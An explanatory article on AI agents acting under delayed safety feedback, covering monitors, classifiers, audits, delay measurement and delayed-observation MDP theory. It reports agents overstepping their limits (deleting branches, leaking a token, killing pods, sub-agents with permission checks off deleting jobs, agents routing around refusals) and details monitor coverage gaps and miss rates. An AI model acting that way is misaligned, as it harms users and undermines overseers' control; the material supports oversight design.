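# Acting under delayed safety feedback in deployed AI agents

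## The problem of acting before the safety verdict arrives

Delayed safety feedback is information about whether an AI agent's action was safe that arrives only after the agent has taken further actions. The delay may be seconds, while a second model checks a command, or days, while an auditor works through logs. In the meantime, the agent can continue as if the action was safe, stop, or continue in a way that allows for the possibility that it was unsafe. How much this choice matters depends on how quickly harm can accumulate before the feedback arrives and how much of that harm can be undone.

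Most of the agents discussed here run on large language models (LLMs). *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an LLM agent as a system in which the model chooses actions and their order. These actions can be calls to software tools, sub-tasks or robot movements. A deployed agent does this with real files, accounts and customers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 such products, selected for how widely people use them. A step is one round in which the agent chooses an action and the world responds. Delays below are in steps unless given in seconds.

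Some steps are hard or impossible to reverse. Dantas and colleagues mention misconfigured deployments, wrong medication recommendations and unauthorized payments. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, lists examples from an internal incident log: one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster, and another attempted migrations on a live production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, with the agent going further than the user had allowed in order to finish the job. This is hard for an observer to recognize because it looks like ordinary problem-solving at the time.

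### Monitors, verdicts and audits

A monitor is a program, model or person that checks the agent's actions for safety. A verdict is the monitor's finding, good or bad, on an action or a whole session, and a flag is a bad verdict. An audit is a slower, more thorough review, usually of many actions together. An action is pending until its verdict arrives, even if it has already taken effect.

A pre-action check must finish before the action takes effect, and it has to be quick because the agent waits for it. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads go ahead unchecked, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that sorts them into allowed and blocked. Its first stage is a fast filter that gives a yes or no, and only the actions it flags get a second look with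 written reasoning. On its own, the filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff and missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions. Adding the second look cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

After-the-fact review runs while the agent keeps working. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reviewer, which Meta runs alongside its coding agents. Every *k* steps (five, in one of the trials), the system sends the session record so far to a reviewing model without waiting for the reply. After each later action, the agent's software checks whether a review has come back and, if so, inserts the advice into the conversation. The reviewer looks for loops, ignored instructions and failing tool calls, which concern quality more than safety, but the timing problem is the same. Nanda and colleagues noticed that late advice was sometimes redundant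 because the agent had already recovered. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, points out a worse case, in which severe misbehaviour cascades into an unrecoverable failure before the inspection finishes.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a review of sessions that the company's safety pipeline had already flagged. In May and June 2026, a model re-graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These results can change how later sessions run, but they came too late to prevent harm in the sessions reviewed.

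Faster monitors help when the delay comes from a slow model or a busy reviewer, but not when the evidence does not exist yet. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows an online guide while setting up a code repository. The guide tells it to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever somebody saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such hooks. This one tries to send the user's private key to an attacker, but that shows only when the hook runs, several steps after the agent wrote it. A monitor that must allow or refuse the write immediately will either break ordinary setups or let the malicious script in.

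### A running example

Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records from an old database to a new one, one batch per step. Most batches go through correctly, but occasionally one is harmful. For example, the conversion might attach payments to the wrong customer or overwrite newer records with older ones. A monitor compares the old and new records and sends back a verdict on each batch, possibly many steps later.

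| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | probability that a batch is harmful, before any verdict | 0.02 |
| $G$ | gain from a good batch | 1 |
| $L$ | loss from a harmful batch | 20 |
| $c$ | cost of each step spent waiting | 0.02 |
| $s$ | share of harmful batches that the monitor catches | 0.83 |
| $f$ | share of good batches that the monitor wrongly flags | 0.004 |

The values of $p$, $G$, $L$ and $c$ are invented for illustration, in arbitrary units. Those of $s$ and $f$ match the error rates of Anthropic's full classifier, which missed 17% of overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10% to 30%. Anthropic's classifier also judges commands before they run, so a reviewer who can inspect the migrated records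 afterwards has more information and might do better.

### States, observations and beliefs

The standard mathematics for step-by-step choice starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. At step $t$ the world is in some state $x_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the odds of the next state depend on those two things only:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t).$$

Each step also brings a reward or a penalty, and the agent tries to maximize the total. In the migration, the state would include which records are now wrong and whether the conversion script has a fault. In an MDP, the agent can see all of this when it chooses an action.

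It usually can't. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, keeps the same hidden machinery but gives the agent only an observation $o_t$, such as an error message or a row count, whose odds depend on the state and on the action that led there:

$$O(o_t \mid x_t, a_{t-1}).$$

The agent then has to work from a belief, its probability distribution over states given the history $h_t$ of everything it has seen and done:

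$$b_t(x) = \Pr(x_t = x \mid h_t).$$

Histories get long, and the number of possible ones grows exponentially with time, so it is worth knowing what the agent can safely forget. A sufficient statistic is a summary $\sigma(h_t)$ that allows decisions as good as the whole history would. *Sampling to Achieve the Goal* (2024), a paper on controlling a distant system from stale measurements, puts the condition as an equality between the lowest expected future costs:

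$$\min \mathbb{E}[\text{future cost} \mid h_t] = \min \mathbb{E}[\text{future cost} \mid \sigma(h_t)].$$

In a POMDP the belief is such a summary. An agent that updates its belief correctly can throw the raw log away and lose nothing, at least as far as its decisions go. (An auditor may still want the log.)

### Which kind of delay is a late flag?

Neither model has any delay in it so far. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, distinguish three kinds that can be added:

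- Observation delay: information about the state arrives late.
- Action delay: an action takes effect at a later step than the one at which the agent chose it.
- Cost delay: the cost of an action falls due some steps after the action.

A late flag is an observation delay rather than a cost delay, because in the migration the loss happens at the step when the harmful batch lands in the new database, and only the report of it is late. The two kinds of delay affect an agent differently. Liotet (2023) notes in the doctoral thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* that late rewards usually slow an agent's learning without changing how well it performs in the end. Late observations are harder to handle because the agent must choose its next action without knowing the current state of the world, however much it has already learned. A flag can also serve as a late cost signal if the agent or its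 operator uses it to adjust how cautious the agent should be in future.

An operator can also introduce action delay on purpose. If the new records sit in a staging area for ten steps before customers' systems read them, the action takes effect ten steps late, so a flag that arrives by then is in time.

A safety monitor gives an agent worse information than the classical model of delayed observation does. In the usual delayed MDP, the agent eventually sees the old state exactly. In a POMDP, it gets partial information about the current state and, as Liotet notes, usually never learns what the past states were. A real verdict tends to be both late and unreliable. The monitor in the example misses 17% of harmful batches, so even a good verdict on an old batch leaves some doubt. The delay can also vary. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) lets each observation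 have its own delay, so at some steps nothing new arrives. Other signals can supply some of the missing information. Liotet, following Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, observes that when costs show up promptly, they carry information about a state the agent cannot yet see. For the migration agent, a sudden run of failed customer log-ins would provide such information well before any formal verdict.

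What should the agent conclude when a flag does come in? A flag on an old action is evidence about the present only through what has happened since. Suppose a verdict $v$ about the state $d$ steps ago arrives now, and the agent has observed nothing else in between. Its belief about the present is

$$b_t(x) = \sum_{x'} \Pr(x_{t-d} = x' \mid h_{t-d}, v)\; \Pr(x_t = x \mid x_{t-d} = x',\, a_{t-d}, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

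The first factor is what the verdict implies about the past. The second is how the situation has changed since then with each action taken. Delayed-decision models therefore record those actions in an augmented state.

Suppose a flag about batch 40 reaches the agent at step 52. If the script misreads a date format that occurs in every batch, batches 41 to 51 are probably damaged too, and batch 52 will be next. If the agent replaced the script at step 45 for an unrelated reason, the damage probably stops at batch 44. If batch 40 contained one unusual customer file, the flag is almost no evidence about the other batches. The message is identical in all three cases. An agent that treats it as a report on the current batch will halt a working migration in one case and, in another, repair only batch 40 and leave eleven damaged batches.

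### Act, wait, hold or decline

While verdicts are pending, the agent has four choices at each step. It can act by migrating the next batch into the live database. It can wait, spending the step idle in case a verdict arrives, with a penalty of $c$. It can hold the effect by converting the batch and writing it to a copy that no customer system reads, then release it on a good verdict or decide what to do with it at a deadline. Or it can decline, leaving the batch in place for a person to handle.

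Holding looks like the best of these options when it is available, since the work continues and nothing irreversible happens. Hempel and colleagues built their monitor around it, staging file changes in a copy that only the agent can see, but they found that requests to outside parties are different. If the agent needs the real reply before it can continue, somebody has to decide whether to allow the request before it is sent, so holding it is no better than waiting.

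Waiting for every verdict usually doesn't change what the agent does, because most batches are good, and an imperfect monitor can still miss a harmful one. When the monitor is a person, constant waiting also makes the verdicts worse. Claude Code's older default asked the user to approve each command, and by August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these prompts and started a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts bypassed. A study of 1,053 paid testers replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was assessing its own product, so the gap between people and the automated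 check may well be smaller in ordinary use, but these limitations less easily explain the decline in refusals over a session.

Declining whenever there is doubt has its own drawbacks. When Hempel and colleagues set their monitor to refuse every action it could not confirm as safe under its written policy, the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks, and attacks succeeded about as often as with holding. Refusals can also push an agent towards other unsafe actions. Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents handling transactions in which the safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a safety violation, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues warn that this finding rests on a single study.

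Never waiting for the verdict fails for a different reason. Losses are rare but large, and a fault that causes one harmful action tends to cause another. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, an agent deep in a long session tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A pre-action check stopped it. A reviewer reading the log five steps later would have flagged the problem correctly, but too late to prevent most of the damage.

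Claude Code currently combines these choices, depending on the type of action. Reads run immediately. Riskier commands wait for a short check, and after a refusal the agent looks for another approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review what the agent does. Changes to a live customer database clearly fall into this category, but how long the migration agent should be willing to wait for its reviewer remains an open question.

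## Measuring how late safety feedback is

How long the migration agent should wait for its reviewer depends partly on how late the reviewer's verdicts usually are. An operator can measure this delay from logs if the logs record an identifier and a time for each action and verdict from the start. The operator also has to list every signal that could reveal a harmful action and count how many steps the agent took before each verdict reached it.

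### Listing the signals

In the migration, the signals include the monitor's verdicts, database errors, failed customer log-ins, complaints, and perhaps an accountant's quarterly reconciliation. For each signal, the operator should note what evidence it is based on, whether it can stop an action or only report it, and what share of actions it covers.

Low coverage can matter more than slow feedback. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, gives sampling rates for Anthropic's offline monitors of internal traffic. The monitor that reads both prompts and responses checks 25% of the consequential tool calls made through common coding-agent software, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. An action sampled at 0.2% has a 99.8% chance of never being checked by this monitor, however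 fast the monitor runs. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

OpenAI monitored far more of its internal coding agents' traffic, reaching 99.9% by March 2026. Most of the rest came from custom or local setups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most capable models. It received the full conversation, including tool calls and written reasoning.

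Some agents run outside every monitor on the list. In one case from the commentary, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. The agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

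### Recording actions and verdicts

Every action needs an identifier, and a sub-agent's actions also need the identifier of the agent that started it. Each verdict should carry the identifier of the action or session it concerns. Otherwise a flag on batch 40 that arrives at step 52 looks like a flag on batch 52.

Measuring the delay requires more than one timestamp per verdict. *Before the First Edit?* (2026), a paper on when guidance reaches coding agents, separates five observations: the run's assignment, whether its configuration made it eligible for guidance, whether the trigger fired, whether the guidance arrived, and whether the source files changed. Source files can change without the trigger firing, because an agent can edit them from the command line instead of in the editor that the trigger monitors. For safety feedback, the equivalent times are when the agent chose the action,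 when the action took effect, when the monitor issued its verdict, when the verdict reached a person or system able to act on it, and when the agent's behaviour changed. In Meta's Wink system, for instance, the agent doesn't read finished advice until its current action ends.

The measurement also has to start when the problem begins, which can be long before anyone reports it. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors obtained a key that gave them access to a restricted model for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the leak within 90 minutes of learning about it. A log that starts with the report would show a delay of at most 90 minutes and omit most of the two weeks.

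Logging software can also miss events. Claude Code, for example, reports successful and failed tool calls through two separate hooks, as Modgil (2026) points out in *Bistable by Construction*, a study of monitors that track an agent's state over time. A logger attached only to the hook for successful calls never records the failed ones, so the log contains too few steps and the gaps between them look too long.

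An operator who logs only how long a tool runs will also miss any time spent waiting for permission. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 357,000 steps from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex records both how long a tool call took from start to finish and how long the tool itself ran. Across 253,000 calls, these totalled 418 and 342 hours respectively. The difference, which can include time spent waiting for approval, was 0.13 seconds per call at the median but 10 seconds at the 99th percentile. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the 99th-percentile figure reflects approvals of shell commands.

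The log should open an entry for each expected verdict as soon as the agent acts, so that missing verdicts are visible. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from the contractors who provide human feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so flagged traffic reached no reviewer. A log of received verdicts would have shown no late ones during those eleven months, but if the log had included an entry for each verdict due, the operator would have seen millions that never closed. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept, which flagged 62 apart from deliberate safety tests, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse.

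### From seconds to steps

Let $t_j$ be the time at which the agent chooses action $j$, and $v_i$ the time at which the verdict on an earlier action $i$ reaches it. The delay in steps is

$$D_i = \min\{\, j > i : t_j \ge v_i \,\} - i.$$

If the flag on batch 40 arrives after the agent has chosen batch 51 but before it chooses batch 52, the delay is 12 steps. Operators with good timestamps can count the steps directly, and others usually estimate the number by dividing the delay in seconds by the time per step.

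Accounts differ on whether the 30-minute figure for OpenAI's monitoring system refers to the monitor's own review or to human review. A researcher who works on the system says that higher-severity cases go to a person within 30 minutes, so the person's reading time is additional. If the 30 minutes starts only when a session ends, feedback on early actions in a long session arrives even later.

Modgil measured a median of 1.53 seconds between actions. At that pace, an agent takes $1{,}800/1.53 \approx 1{,}180$ actions in 30 minutes. But the measurement comes from only 65 intervals in five debugging runs, in which a small, fast model (gpt-5.4-mini) worked on small code repositories. Sreenivasa (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, timed 3,549 steps by customer-service agents and found a median wait of 2.7 seconds for each model reply, with 90% of waits between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds. Tool calls add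 to this time. In the traces Zhu and colleagues collected, the average step took about 28 seconds, including tool calls.

| Measurement | Seconds per step | Steps in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Modgil: median interval, small debugging runs | 1.53 | 1,180 |
| Sreenivasa: median model wait, customer service | 2.7 | 670 |
| Zhu and colleagues: mean step, everyday coding | 28 | 64 |

Part of this gap comes from the choice between median and mean step time. The number of steps in a long window is roughly its length divided by the *mean* step time, because a few slow steps use up much of the window. Using the median therefore overestimates the number of steps. In the coding traces, the median time was 4.9 seconds for the model and 0.1 seconds for tools, which would give about 360 steps in 30 minutes instead of 64.

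Dividing the feedback delay by the mean step time can understate the danger, though. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls in these traces but 85% of tool time, and the agent does nothing else while it waits for them. Without those calls, the average step would take about 14 seconds, which gives nearly 130 steps in 30 minutes. An agent that makes a mistake during a busy stretch can therefore take twice as many further steps as the overall mean implies, so it is better to count steps from timestamps.

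A delay counted in agent steps stops growing when the agent is paused. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a newer monitor for long-running agents that reviews the whole session as it develops. It can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the agent should continue. If the user takes an hour to look, that hour adds no steps to the delay.

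### Monitors tuned to clock time

Some monitors keep a running score that rises with each worrying event and fades with time, and they raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If the designer sets the fading in seconds, the same behaviour can produce different alarms depending on how fast the agent works. Modgil's simplest version is

$$s_i = \min\!\left(1,\; s_{i-1}\,2^{-\Delta t/150} + 0.15\,e_i\right),$$

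where $e_i$ is 1 if action $i$ returned an error and 0 otherwise, $\Delta t$ is the number of seconds since the previous action, and the alarm threshold is 0.7. The score halves every 150 seconds.

If the agent acts once a minute, the score loses 24% between actions. Even if every action fails, the score can never exceed $0.15/0.242 \approx 0.62$, so the alarm cannot go off. At one action every 1.53 seconds, the score loses only 0.7% between actions, and an agent that makes an error in every tenth action eventually pushes it to the maximum. The score then takes 77 seconds, or about 50 actions without an error, to fall back below the threshold.

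Modgil found the same pattern with a more elaborate score by replaying 20 recorded debugging runs at different spacings between actions. At one second or less, the score passed the threshold in every run and stayed above it. At 30 seconds it passed the threshold in five runs, at 60 seconds in one, and at 150 seconds in none. A detector that discounts per action instead of per second gave identical alarms at every spacing. Raising an alarm only at the moment the score crosses the threshold reduced the alarms to at most three per run. Neither result shows that the alarms came at useful moments, and on the one run that people had labelled, Modgil's redesigned triggers did not reliably match the points where the labellers would have stepped in.

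Modgil first presented constant alarms as normal for autonomous coding, then narrowed the claim to the small, fast loop in the experiment. A companion study had found that leading models in a production coding tool acted more slowly, and that in its shorter sessions the score never built up enough to raise an alarm. Traces from Zhu and colleagues suggest that everyday coding falls between these extremes, with a typical step of about 5 seconds and an average of 28. An operator who moves a monitor from one agent to another should therefore check every setting measured in seconds.

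### Long tails and missing verdicts

An average delay can mislead when a few waits are very long. In the coding traces, the median time before the user's next message was 1.4 minutes, but the mean was 46.7 minutes. The mean exceeded even the 90th percentile, 20.6 minutes, because one wait in a hundred lasted at least 13.9 hours. An agent that had already waited 20.6 minutes therefore had about a one-in-ten chance of waiting at least 13.9 hours. These waits include reading, typing and overnight breaks, so they are only a rough guide to how long a safety approval would take.

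Audits are slower. Anthropic published its second risk report in mid-August 2026, covering February to July. A reader who relied on it would have learned of an incident two weeks to six months after it happened, though the company's staff may have known much sooner.

Suppose the migration monitor returns 90% of its verdicts after 5 steps and the other 10% after 200. The mean delay is 24.5 steps, but no verdict arrives near that time. Holding each batch in staging for 25 steps therefore covers the same 90% of verdicts as holding it for 5, which the operator can see only from the whole distribution.

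Estimating the distribution has a complication. When the operator examines the log, some recent batches will still be pending, and leaving them out makes the monitor look faster than it is, because slow verdicts are the likeliest to be missing. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from survival statistics, uses each pending action up to its current age. Let $n_k$ be the number of actions that the operator has followed for at least $k$ steps and that had no verdict before step $k$, and let $m_k$ be the number of these whose verdict came at step $k$. Then

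$$\Pr(D > d) \approx \prod_{k=1}^{d}\left(1 - \frac{m_k}{n_k}\right).$$

If this curve levels off above zero, the level is the share of actions that never get a verdict. For a monitor that samples 25% of actions, it would level off at 0.75. The method assumes that recent actions face the same delays as older ones, which is false during an outage. What an agent should infer about a particular action from a missing verdict depends on why verdicts go missing, which this curve doesn't show.

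### Backlogs and outages

Delays do more damage when they occur together. Suppose a fault in the conversion script makes every batch from now on harmful. The monitor flags each batch independently with probability 0.83, and the agent stops at the first flag.

If delays are independent, each batch has a $0.83 \times 0.9 \approx 0.75$ chance of producing a flag within 5 steps. When the first batch's verdict is slow, the warning usually comes from the second or third. On average, the agent damages about 5.3 batches and loses 107 units.

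Now suppose that the slow verdicts all come from backlogs. One time in ten, the monitor is overloaded and *every* verdict takes 200 steps. Each verdict taken alone has the same distribution of delays as before, but now the later verdicts can't make up for the first. The average damage is

$$0.9 \times 5.2 + 0.1 \times 200.2 \approx 24.7 \text{ batches},$$

or a loss of 494 units, more than four times as much. A histogram of delays would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the operator can check how often a late verdict follows another late one. If delays are independent, the answer is about 10%, and if they come from long backlogs, it is close to 100%.

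Human review routinely produces such clusters of late feedback. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and delivered three sets of code changes by morning. If nobody checks before then, every late-evening action waits for review until the same person wakes up. At 28 seconds a step, seven hours is about 900 steps. Feedback can also be late because reviewers have more sessions than they can check. After automatic filtering, about 50 of Anthropic's internal agent sessions reach researchers for manual review each week. If the researchers could review no more than that, they would need ten weeks to get through 500 suspicious sessions produced at once by a fault.

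### Checks that the agent waits for

A pre-action check has a delay of zero steps, but it adds seconds to each action and makes mistakes. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, for example, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool outputs because attackers can plant instructions in them. The classifier therefore can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

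The two stages keep the average wait down. The fast filter flags 8.5% of ordinary actions for the second stage, so if the stages take $t_1$ and $t_2$ seconds, an ordinary action waits $t_1 + 0.085\,t_2$ seconds on average. The second stage also reuses most of the first stage's computation, because their prompts differ only in the last instruction.

Besides being small, the set of 52 overeager actions leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic drew it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The real miss rate may therefore be higher than 17%. On a third test set, of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the filter alone missed 1.8% and the full check missed 5.7%.

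Anthropic has since changed the classifier. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public, and reports that its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, catching about half of those it had previously missed, though it now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The miss rates of 17% and 7% come from different tests, so they don't show a trend. Anthropic also added categories of action that the classifier should never approve. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from August 14, 2026, and on October 22 Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week.

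Such a check is also hard to judge by how often it intervenes. At the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But the median session in the traces from Zhu and colleagues had 25 tool calls. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls, about 9.5% of 25-call sessions would include a refusal ($1 - 0.996^{25} \approx 0.095$) even if the agent never did anything dangerous.

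*Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) measured how much time a more thorough reviewer adds. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, proposed tool calls, and a second copy of it reviewed them before execution, with up to five rounds of revision.

| Task | Measure | Without reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool call | mean | 1.27 s | 7.87 s |
| | median | 0.79 s | 4.44 s |
| | 95th percentile | 3.53 s | 22.1 s |
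| Multi-turn task | mean | 158.7 s | 384.3 s |
| | median | 116.2 s | 259.0 s |
| | 95th percentile | 469.1 s | 988.0 s |

With the reviewer, single calls took 6.2 times as long on average and multi-turn tasks 2.4 times as long. The reviewer added similar time in both settings, 6.6 seconds per single call and about 5.6 seconds per turn. The multiple is smaller for multi-turn tasks mainly because an ordinary turn already took about 4 seconds. Ta and colleagues instead attribute the smaller multiple to long tasks spreading the added time over about 40 turns, but the reviewer ran almost once per turn.

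The added seconds are therefore more useful for planning than either multiple. An extra 5.6 seconds would make the average 28-second coding step 20% longer, but it would make a typical step in Modgil's fast loop four to five times as long.

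## What the agent must keep track of when the delay is fixed

Suppose the operator has measured the monitor's delay, and every verdict arrives exactly $d$ steps late. Suppose also that each verdict reveals the old state without error. Real monitors meet neither condition, but this case has an exact solution, and the solutions for messier cases build on it.

In this version of the migration, the system is either healthy or broken. Each migrated batch has a 0.02 chance of breaking a healthy system, for example by scrambling the table that links payments to customers. The batch that breaks the system is harmful, and so is every batch after it, but reading records does no harm.

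### The last observed state and the actions since

At step $t$ the agent has just learned the state $x_{t-d}$, and it remembers what it has done since then. Together these make up the augmented state:

$$z_t = (x_{t-d},\, a_{t-d},\, a_{t-d+1},\, \dots,\, a_{t-1}).$$

This is a sufficient statistic, so the agent can forget everything older. To plan, it needs the odds of what it will see next and the expected reward of each action. The next thing it will see is $x_{t-d+1}$, with odds

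$$P(x_{t-d+1} \mid x_{t-d}, a_{t-d}),$$

and both conditions are entries in $z_t$. The rest of $z_{t+1}$ is the old list of actions with the oldest removed and $a_t$ added at the end, which involves no chance at all. For the expected reward, the agent forecasts the present state by applying the transition odds $d$ times and summing over the states it hasn't seen:

$$\Pr(x_t \mid z_t) = \sum_{x_{t-d+1},\dots,x_{t-1}} \;\prod_{i=t-d}^{t-1} P(x_{i+1} \mid x_i, a_i).$$

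It then averages the reward $r(x_t, a_t)$ over this forecast. Neither calculation uses anything older than $x_{t-d}$, because in an MDP the current state and action determine the probabilities of what follows. The sequence $z_t, z_{t+1}, \dots$ is therefore an MDP without delay, and any method for solving MDPs works on it.

The argument assumes that no other signal gives the agent information about the last $d$ steps. If failed log-ins reach the agent promptly, they belong in the augmented state too.

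*Markov Decision Processes with State-Information Lag* (Brooks and Leondes, 1972) established the result for a lag of one step. It also proposed comparing the best long-run return under the lag with the best under perfect information, since the difference is the most a better information system could be worth. *Closed-loop control with delayed information* (Altman and Nain, 1992) extended the result to longer delays and applied it to a controller that admits traffic to a queue whose length it observes after a delay. The best policy slows arrivals once the last known length passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the controller's last action, because that action has already changed the queue by an amount the controller can't observe yet.

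Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht gave a proof in 2003 that also covers action and cost delays. It uses the fact that an agent can count an action's cost at a later step than the one that incurred it, as long as it discounts the cost correctly. The agent can therefore count the cost of the action from $d$ steps ago, whose starting state it now knows, instead of forecasting the cost of its current action. Both methods rank policies in the same order.

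The list of actions matters because damage persists. Suppose the last verdict was that the system was healthy five steps ago. If the agent has migrated a batch at every step since, the chance that the system is now broken is $1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$. If the agent instead migrated three batches and spent the other two steps reading records, the chance is $1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$, even though the last verdict is the same.

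Such differences can change the decision. With a gain of 1 from a good batch and a loss of 20 from a harmful one, migrating the next batch has positive expected value only if its chance of harm is below $1/21$, or about 4.8%. After $n$ unverified migrations, that chance is $1 - 0.98^{n+1}$, which is 4.0% for $n = 1$ and 5.9% for $n = 2$. An agent that ignores the value of waiting should therefore migrate the next batch after one unverified migration but not after two. If harm struck each batch independently, as in the original example, the log would not help predict harm in the next batch, and the agent would not need it.

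The order of the actions can matter as well as their number. If the agent can also repair the system, a repair after four migrations guarantees that the system is healthy, while a repair before them leaves a 7.8% chance that it is broken.

### When observation delay and action delay are the same problem

An agent may see the state five steps late and act at once, or see the present state but have its actions take effect five steps later. In either case, it must choose an action for a state five steps beyond the last one it has seen, and it knows the five actions that come in between. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht showed that the two kinds of delay lead to the same augmented MDP and that their lengths add, so an agent with a three-step observation delay and a two-step action delay has to remember five actions.

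Later authors have often cited this equivalence without its conditions. According to *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026), the 2003 proof assumes that the process runs forever and that costs arrive later than observations. The paper proves the equivalence for tasks of any length and for agents that see only part of the state, provided that delayed actions take effect in the order the agent chose them and that both agents choose their first $d$ actions from the same starting information. Under these conditions, any fixed policy produces each sequence of states and actions with the same probability under either kind of delay.

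A staging area often violates the condition about order. If the operator can cancel a staged batch when a flag arrives, the agent has an option that an agent with only an observation delay lacks. The equivalence then fails, and the agent with the staging area has the advantage.

The equivalence also does not cover learning. Under an action delay, the reward that arrives now comes from a choice made $d$ steps ago, so a standard learning algorithm that credits it to the latest choice learns from mismatched choices and rewards. Sintes and colleagues avoid this by holding each choice in a buffer until its own reward arrives. They also trained agents under observation delay and ran them successfully under action delay without retraining.

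Their results for teams are relevant to agents that start sub-agents. An agent's last observation and its own actions are enough when nobody else can affect its part of the world. They were not enough in a test where two agents had to pass through the same narrow corridor without colliding, because each agent's position also depended on the other's unseen moves. If two agents write to the same customer database, each needs the other's actions in its log.

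### What the delay costs even with a perfect log

The augmented state allows the best decisions possible under the delay, but these can be much worse than the best decisions without the delay. *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A system has two working states, each with its own correct action, and a wrong action shuts it down permanently. After a correct action, the system moves to the first state with probability $1-\delta$ and to the second with probability $\delta$. The agent earns 1 for each correct action in the first state. A reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1.

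An agent that sees the present state never makes a mistake. With a delay of one step, the agent can only guess which working state it is in, and sooner or later it guesses wrong. The ratio of the best achievable value with the delay to the value without it is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{(1-\gamma\delta)\,(1-\gamma(1-\delta))}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent keeps 34% of the value when $\delta = 0.02$ and 4% when $\delta = 0.5$. When $\delta = 0$ it loses nothing, because it can calculate the present state exactly. The example is extreme in that a single error ends everything, but safety monitors are meant for irreversible errors.

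Bander and White (1999) proved in *Markov decision processes with noise-corrupted and delayed state observations* that shortening the delay never makes the best policy worse. They also derived a measure of what an operator gains by receiving observations $d-1$ steps late instead of $d$. As the delay grows without limit, the problem approaches one in which the agent never observes anything.

### How the augmented state grows

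With $|S|$ possible states and $|A|$ possible actions, the augmented state can take

$$|S| \times |A|^d$$

values. Suppose the migration agent has four actions: migrate a batch, read records, write a batch to a staging copy, or do nothing. With two states, that makes $2 \times 4^5 = 2{,}048$ values at a delay of 5 and about 2.1 million at a delay of 10. Thirty minutes of everyday coding came to about 64 steps in the traces described earlier, and a delay of 64 steps gives roughly $7 \times 10^{38}$ values.

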